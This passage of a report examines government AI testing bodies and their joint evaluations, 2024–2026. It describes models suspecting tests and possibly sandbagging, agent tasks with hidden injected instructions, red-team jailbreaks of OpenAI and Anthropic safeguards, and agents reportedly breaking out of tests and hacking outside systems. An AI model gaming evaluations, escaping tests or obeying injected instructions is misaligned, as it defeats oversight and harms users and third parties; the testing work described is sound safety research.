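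### When a model suspects a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026, the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some claims much more than others. Testers can still report misbehaviour, which is real even if the model suspected a test. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret because, as Rost noted, the model may be adjusting to the test. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. But a model that fails may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 the institute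 published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging.

Suppose a tester runs 100 alignment tests on a model that suspects a test in 96 of them, and it behaves well every time. Only four runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and with so few, the Wilson interval for the rate of bad behaviour goes up to about 49%. The tester can claim that the model behaves well when it suspects a test, but can say very little about how it behaves otherwise. Even those four runs are doubtful, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

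## 2024 to 2026: testing bodies in other countries and their joint work

The British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed an agreement the two governments signed in April 2024. The governments wanted their institutes to share access to models, work towards a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint exercise on a public model, and they planned to explore staff exchanges. Neither government promised to accept the other's findings. In the joint tests late that year, each institute mostly set its own tasks, so the results couldn't show whether two competent teams would get the same answer from the same test.

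At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, their testing bodies launched an international network in San Francisco. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, plus the European Commission. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement but were not among the network's founders.

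### Routes taken in seven countries

Governments could build a new testing body or give the work to an existing laboratory. In May 2024, Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up in 2022, as its AI safety institute. France paired Inria, its national computer science institute, with LNE, its measurement laboratory, and now contributes to the network through the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Japan created a new institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency to work on evaluations, possible standards and international coordination.

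The dates and budgets below come mostly from two 2024 surveys, one by Araujo and colleagues and the other by CFG, a European think tank, titled *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Their comparative tables don't cover staff numbers. A dash marks other missing information.

| Country | Kind of body | Start | Budget | One technical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | New institute in an existing agency | February 2024 | Unclear | Co-led a joint test in ten languages |
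| Singapore | Existing research centre | June 2022 | S$50 million to set up the centre | Ran the models in all ten languages |
| South Korea | — | — | — | Translated hacking tasks into Korean |
| Canada | New institute | — | C$50 million over five years | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| France | Centre run by two existing laboratories | July 2024 | Unclear | Private set of 13,000 hacking prompts |
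| India | — | — | — | — |
| Australia | New institute | Announced November 2025, due to open early 2026 | A$29.9 million | Ran hacking tests on AI agents before the institute existed |

The budgets are hard to compare. Singapore's grant paid for a centre with a wider remit, two years before anyone called the centre a safety institute. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre's $10 million. Singapore's converted centre had already red-teamed a frontier model by autumn 2024, although CFG thought new institutes might move faster than converted ones.

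A founding date is also a poor guide to skill. Australia helped found the network in 2024 and used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for the joint test of February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It did not announce its own institute until that November. The blog hey.paris questioned what the institute would add, since Australia builds no frontier models and may have to test them after their release elsewhere. The institute could check how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules, which foreign testers are unlikely to do.

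Araujo and colleagues described a debate in India, but no institute. Participants acknowledged that safety was relevant, but cared most about what AI would do for health, education and agriculture. The network later arranged to meet at India's 2026 AI summit, but the UK institute did not list India among the network's ten members that year.

China is also outside the network. In 2024 a group called the Chinese AI Safety Network brought together several research organisations, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and no public news of anything the group had done. Its website was only in English, and they suspected that its members would have carried out the projects described there without it. On that evidence, the group had no testing record of its own, and other governments had no Chinese state findings to assess.

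### Three teams, one model and different scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They met every week in October and November 2024 to compare their work. The tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the teams chose them to learn how to run a test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

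One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% when the Americans tested it and 89.9% when the Singaporeans did.

The teams then shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text. If the correct answer is 18 and the model ends with "18 dollars in total", strict software may mark this wrong, while more lenient software finds the number. The other was the limit on the length of the model's reasoning, because a model that reaches the limit partway through a calculation never gives an answer. Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

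| Team | Maths test | Reading test | How the team prompted the model in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The American margin of error, half a point, covers chance variation but not software faults. One such fault had moved Singapore's result by more than six points. If the institutes had published separately, readers would have seen that the model got 10% of the problems wrong in Singapore and under 4% in Washington, and would probably have concluded that one of the teams was incompetent.

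The differences in the reading test had another cause. In that test, SQuAD2.0, the model reads a passage and answers a question about it, or recognises that the passage contains no answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong in the answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

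If the correct answer is "red brick" and the model writes "old red brick wall", its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is about 67%.

The gap of more than nine points arose because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions to the model, while the British team had deliberately kept them basic. Both scores are valid measures of different things. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help a determined attacker should try hard to get the best out of it, as the Americans did. Basic instructions are a better guide to what a casual user will get. If a government publishes only the score, readers cannot tell which of these it measured.

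The teams could find the fault in the maths test because the questions and the model were public and each institute was willing to share its code with the others.

### The tests in ten languages

The Americans had also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples they gave it were in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages. The members decided they needed native speakers.

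Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) published the results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Members translated or checked questions in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing 6,000 new prompts. They tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, against requests involving privacy, crime and intellectual property, and against jailbreaks. Another model marked the answers, and people who knew each language reviewed the marks.

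The automated marks looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with those marks in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. A small institute with good linguists could therefore find errors that a richer one would have missed. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other about what counted as an acceptable answer, even within one language and with a detailed guide, and some languages had few reviewers.

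Britain also ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one public and one from France. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect, the British software, which spared them much of the checking they had done in November.

### The tests of agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Singapore led one half, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Britain led the other half, on hacking. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), names 70 contributors.

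In the fraud and leakage tests, some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group tested whether the agent noticed a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets a user asked it to post. The tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money.

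The testers did not name the two agents. Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed about 23%. An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combined harmful behavior with these other failures, and Seah and colleagues recommended reporting each type of task separately.

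Two other models marked the agents' work, and human markers disagreed with them on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. The models were usually more lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the models classed the request as benign. If the human markers were right, a testing body that relied on these models alone would have got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

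For the hacking half, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on 119 tasks. They began with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Giving new instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. The choice of tasks mattered far more. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the easier tasks and 10.5% of the harder ones.

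This seems to contradict what the maths test showed, possibly because the agents were weak and the teams had begun with shared software. A more capable agent might have made better use of the extra text. Faults in the virtual machines also affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

One of the two published accounts misreports an experiment with temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. In the full report, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was unaffected. The UK institute's summary swaps the two models, but the detailed results in the full report support the full report's version.

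The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used its centre's version of the harder hacking tasks.

### The EU AI Office: powers first, testers later

Unlike the UK institute, which hired testers and still has no legal powers, the European Union started with legal powers and recruited testers later. The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD, to oversee the EU's AI Act, and later made it Europe's safety institute as well. CFG complained that more than 104 days after the office's launch, it still had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The British taskforce had named research leaders within 81 days. CFG suggested that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave the science to a new institution, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

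Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A developer that refuses to share a model with the AI Office now risks a fine, whereas one that declined to share a model with Britain in 2024 risked some bad publicity. Rules in force since 10 August cover how developers must technically provide access to a model and how independent experts are appointed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

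The office has found it harder to recruit people who can use these powers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had hired Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, but that senior posts remained empty. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser only days before enforcement began, more than two years after the office's launch.

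Estimates of the European AI Office's technical staffing vary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people that July. In August, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026). Combined, they were still smaller than the UK institute's technical team.

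European recruits may also have to divide their time, since in July 2026 EU Careers (2026) advertised for specialists to build benchmarks, run evaluations and help investigate breaches of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office hires outside specialists to fill the gap. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots, covering risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A group led by the American nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot. Over three years, the group will describe how people might misuse models, and will develop tests and assess frontier models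 for the office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won work on social risks.

Contractors give the office expertise that would take years to hire, but it still needs enough specialists of its own to recognise a poor test. If a company challenges a finding, officials will have to defend a contractor's work. SecureBio (2026), a member of the FAR.AI group, had already won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US centre. Sharing a contractor could make European and American results easier to compare, but both governments might also miss the same risks.

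### The first investigations

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The most serious cases concerned OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

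On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. Whether the exemption covers such incidents will affect other companies too, since Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

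So far the office's legal power has given it information rather than technical standing. It could demand documents when those provided voluntarily fell short. But the dispute over these incidents is about how far the law reaches, and the office hasn't had to show that its testers can find something the companies missed. Martino Lena argues that the office also depends on developers' own ideas of what "safe" means and when a test is conclusive. The best public evidence of its skill is still the 2025 hacking exercise, which it helped run a year before it could enforce the Act. Möller was among the contributors.

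The powers may yet improve the office's science. Companies facing a large fine will pay experts to attack its methods, and other governments would take seriously a finding that withstood those attacks. The office has some independent help, including a panel of 60 scientists that held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. But Uuk (2026) noted criticism in Europe that enforcement was too slow and short of resources, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

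### What the members took from one another

Other governments first recognised the UK institute by copying it. Araujo and colleagues traced the design of the early institutes to Britain. Japan and the United States set up their institutes before Britain had published any results, so their decisions showed approval of the idea more than of the UK's tests.

The sharing of software is better evidence, because it means specialists in several governments worked with each other's tools closely enough to find faults. Members used Britain's Inspect in all three exercises, and in the third they also used HiBayES, a British statistical tool for separating the effects of different test settings. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests on Moonshot, its own preferred platform, and the hacking teams used American code.

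Staff exchanges left much less of a public record. The first joint exercise relied on weekly expert meetings, and the clearest transfer of knowledge between institutions came when Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to Brussels.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The hey.paris blog suggested that the aim may have been to keep the Americans involved, which is plausible, since the US centre had dropped "safety" from its own name that year. The new name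 was also more accurate, because the joint exercises had mostly been about measurement methods.

Members have since agreed on some basics of evaluation, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in 2026 members completed their first guidance for outside evaluators and discussed their work in Seoul.

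There is little sign that members act on one another's results without repeating the tests. The joint exercises were not meant for that. The report on the ten-language test warned against using the test to judge whether a model was unsafe or fit for release, and the agent report didn't name the models. Membership also doesn't guarantee access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new ones from Britain.

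Members would also have to decide how much to share with each other. In 2026 Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would still withhold dangerous questions and the details of successful jailbreaks. Another government would most want to check the tests that involve this material, and in 2024 the three institutes had needed each other's code and logs to agree on a score even in school maths.

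## 2025: new mandates and the reception of published findings

The British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their testing bodies before the international network did the same in December 2025. Both bodies went on testing whether models could help hackers and weapon-makers. But the British government removed one subject from its institute's work, and the American government added the state of Chinese AI to its centre's, which made the centre's findings more useful to politicians and easier to attack.

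### Britain removes bias from the mandate

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would continue to study chemical and biological weapons and hacking. Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images with AI.

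Ministers and the institute played down the change. Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that Sunak's government had also asked the institute to study social effects, such as the manipulation of public opinion and bias in transport and emergency services. It had even invited grant applications on these subjects. Hogarth's description was accurate for most of the tests the institute had published, but it didn't cover all the work the institute had promised to do.

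Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI escaping human control, which turned out to be wrong. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. Later that year, the institute built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, as Beaumont reported. Some research on social effects also survived, including work with Google DeepMind on AI's effect on economic activity.

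The main loss was the work on bias. In his letter, Kyle assigned it to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and to its AI assurance programme, but he mentioned no plan for either to test frontier models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear who else would deal with them.

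Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She feared that officials would use the language of security to approve models for military use after superficial checks, and she wanted evaluators who were "insulated from industry partnerships". Her concern was understandable, since the government had announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the UK institute's new name, but the institute had depended on companies' goodwill under its old name too.

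Staff opinion is harder to judge. In December 2025, Beaumont, then the institute's director, welcomed "a clearer, more focused remit". He and Hogarth could hardly have criticised their ministers' decision in public, so their approval is weak evidence of what the researchers thought.

### The American centre's new tasks

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, criticised the old mandate much more harshly. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The description was odd, because the centre had only ever offered voluntary agreements and advice.

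The centre stayed inside NIST and kept most of its practical work. It would still make agreements with developers, test models for dangers to national security and work with other agencies. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He didn't define "demonstrable", but he probably meant to exclude more speculative dangers. The word echoes the 2024 complaint that NIST had to measure "hypothetical risks".

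The new tasks mattered more for the centre's credibility. It had to compare American AI systems with those of "adversary" countries and look for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system). It also had to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The last two tasks are advocacy, so another government could reasonably wonder whether a body that promotes American companies would publish a result that hurt them.

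Supporters and critics of the change focused on different parts of the mandate. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie relayed the favourable view that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The centre continued to test American models, although Axios recalled a year later that people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. Carvao's description fits the published work better, because the centre's most prominent reports after June 2025 were about Chinese rivals.

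### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

In 2025, the two bodies had their clearest effect on American companies' safeguards. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their products. The testers published very little, so most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long, and NIST also referred readers to the companies' posts.

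The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

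The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it carried out these attacks on the released version, so customers were apparently already exposed to the flaws. The centre might have missed them if it had stopped testing at launch.

The British institute spent longer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

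The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also retrained some of its classifiers, which are models that detect dangerous content. The institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked across many requests required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

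CEPA's account of these findings went further than OpenAI's. CEPA wrote that the institute had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let people develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI said that it had assessed all the reports and that some had led to fixes, but it did not say that it had fixed everything before the launch. It also noted that the testers had information and permissions that a real attacker would lack, so some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find.

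Anthropic let the US and UK governments test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, with models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of flaws but doesn't give their number. Some attacks misled the filters, others disguised harmful text, and several were universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others. In one case it restructured its safeguards because patching the single attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. When it published the post, Anthropic was still using another of the testers' jailbreaks to make improvements.

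Both companies had reasons to praise the work, since doing so showed customers that they took security seriously and pleased two governments. Their actions are more persuasive than their praise, because a company wouldn't rebuild its defences just to be polite. OpenAI's repair within a day suggests that its engineers understood and believed the American report. The findings also went straight to people who could fix the problem, and OpenAI did not need to accept a general theory about AI risk to see that somebody could take over its customers' sessions.

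### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The US centre's report on DeepSeek had a much more divided reception. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose R1 model caused alarm in the United States and briefly sank share prices in January 2025, as McGuire recalled in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In his AI plan, President Trump then directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The government had chosen the subject, though that alone doesn't make the measurements wrong.

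The centre published its results on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- **Ability:** the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
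- **Cost:** one American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- **Jailbreaks:** with a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
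- **Politics:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick's statement on the same page went well beyond these numbers. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests can support a claim that DeepSeek's models were weaker and easier to misuse, but not that foreign AI in general is dangerous, because the centre tested models from only one foreign company.

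The summary itself also leaned towards the American side. Under a heading about DeepSeek's models costing more than comparable American models, it gives a figure of 35% that concerns a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini. It also gives the hijacking result as a ratio without the two underlying rates. Agents that were 12 times as likely to fail could have failed 60% of the time instead of 5%, or 1.2% instead of 0.1%, and the difference would matter a lot to a business.

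The researchers were more careful than the secretary. They described their findings as preliminary and limited to the subjects tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The press mostly reported the warnings. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, also quoted Lutnick, and Axios carried a comment that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". This comment is weak evidence of trust in the centre, because the speaker evidently already believed the conclusion.

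### What the critics got right

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford builds AI models with few restrictions and supports open models, so he had a stake in the argument. Only some of his objections are sound.

He argued that the report blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its downloadable weights, which anyone can run without sending data anywhere. He also stressed that the centre had found no backdoors or spyware. Both facts matter to people worried about spying, but the main security results don't depend on spying. The centre tested downloaded weights, and an agent running them on a company's own computer can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

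Hartford also said, wrongly, that the centre hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. It had included gpt-oss, which is open, though the summary doesn't give that model's results separately. He was right that Llama and Mistral were missing, so readers couldn't tell how much of DeepSeek's weakness was common among open models. He also wanted comparisons with early American models, which might have shown that DeepSeek was behind on safety training but wouldn't have helped a business choosing a model in 2025.

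Hartford's complaint about political bias is stronger. The centre counted how often models repeated the Chinese government's claims but, he noted, ran no similar test for American bias, so its results can't show that the American models were politically neutral. The results do show that models from China tend to repeat official Chinese views, which he found unsurprising given their training data and China's censorship laws.

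Private benchmarks were the hardest issue because Hartford was right that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. But public questions that had leaked into training data may have raised Chinese models' scores more than American models' scores. In a comparison on the blog gleech, Chinese models scored an average of 13.7 percentage points lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. R1-0528, one of the models in the centre's evaluation, fell from 89.3% to 76%, while Claude 4 Opus lost 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one. The blogger called this a "dirty estimate", and the newer questions may also have been harder. The comparison still supports the centre's decision to use questions that developers hadn't seen. The centre could have answered Hartford better by letting an independent team inspect the private tests.

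### Later American tests of Chinese models

The centre's later reports addressed several of these complaints, whether or not in response to Hartford. In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable from China at its release, though behind the leading American ones.

The next major report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), was much better than the first. The centre estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It explained how it ran the model and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its set-up. It also said it had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick ones that favoured American companies. The report contained no statement from Lutnick.

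To combine scores from many benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre estimates abilities and difficulties jointly from all the scores, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

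The gap varied between tests. DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks. It did far worse on abstract reasoning (46% against 79%), moving programs between languages (44% against 78%) and hacking (32% against 71%, with DeepSeek's score estimated from a subset of the tasks). The first two tests weren't public, so the estimate still relied heavily on questions that outsiders couldn't examine. But the reasoning test belonged to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes deliberate bias by the centre less likely.

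The centre contrasted its result with DeepSeek's own data, which it interpreted as showing that the model matched American models about two months old. McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that DeepSeek claimed less in its technical paper, where it said the model's reasoning and agent skills matched those of models from roughly six months earlier. On that reading, DeepSeek and the centre disagreed by only about two months.

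The report also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks, which didn't suit Lutnick's message. In June, a letter about the centre published on Senator Ted Budd's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited the evaluation, so the work was still reaching politicians without a slogan to promote it.

In July the centre assessed a Chinese model even more favourably. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that the centre tried worked on it, whereas hijacking had been one of DeepSeek's worst weaknesses. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it helped with some hacking tasks. The centre used the developer's own instructions for the mathematics tests,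 which raised the scores by 5% to 10% and suggests that it was not trying to make the model look bad.

### British and American estimates of the gap

The UK institute had been measuring how far open-weight models from any developer lagged behind the frontier in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks in cyber ranges. In one range, taking over a company's network required 32 steps, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

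The table sets its results beside the American ones. The last column shows how much older the matching closed model was.

| Model and tester | What the tester measured | Closest match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK | Main cyber range | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
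| GLM-5.2, US | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, US | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK | Main cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two bodies agree where they measured similar things. Both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. They used mostly different tasks, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The American figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 doesn't contradict the British figure of five, because the American score combined hacking with four other subjects.

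The type of hacking task made a bigger difference than the tester's nationality. Open models did relatively well at short tasks but fell behind in long attacks, where a model has to plan and keep going. The British headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap slightly obscures this difference. On the main range, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a frontier model at hacking even when it was new. The institute treated its range results as weaker evidence because it had few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long attack.

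Differences in computing limits probably mattered less. The British tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short task, while the centre had limited DeepSeek V4 to one million "weighted" tokens, a different unit, for hacking challenges. The British institute repeated its comparison with a much higher limit and found the same matches. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

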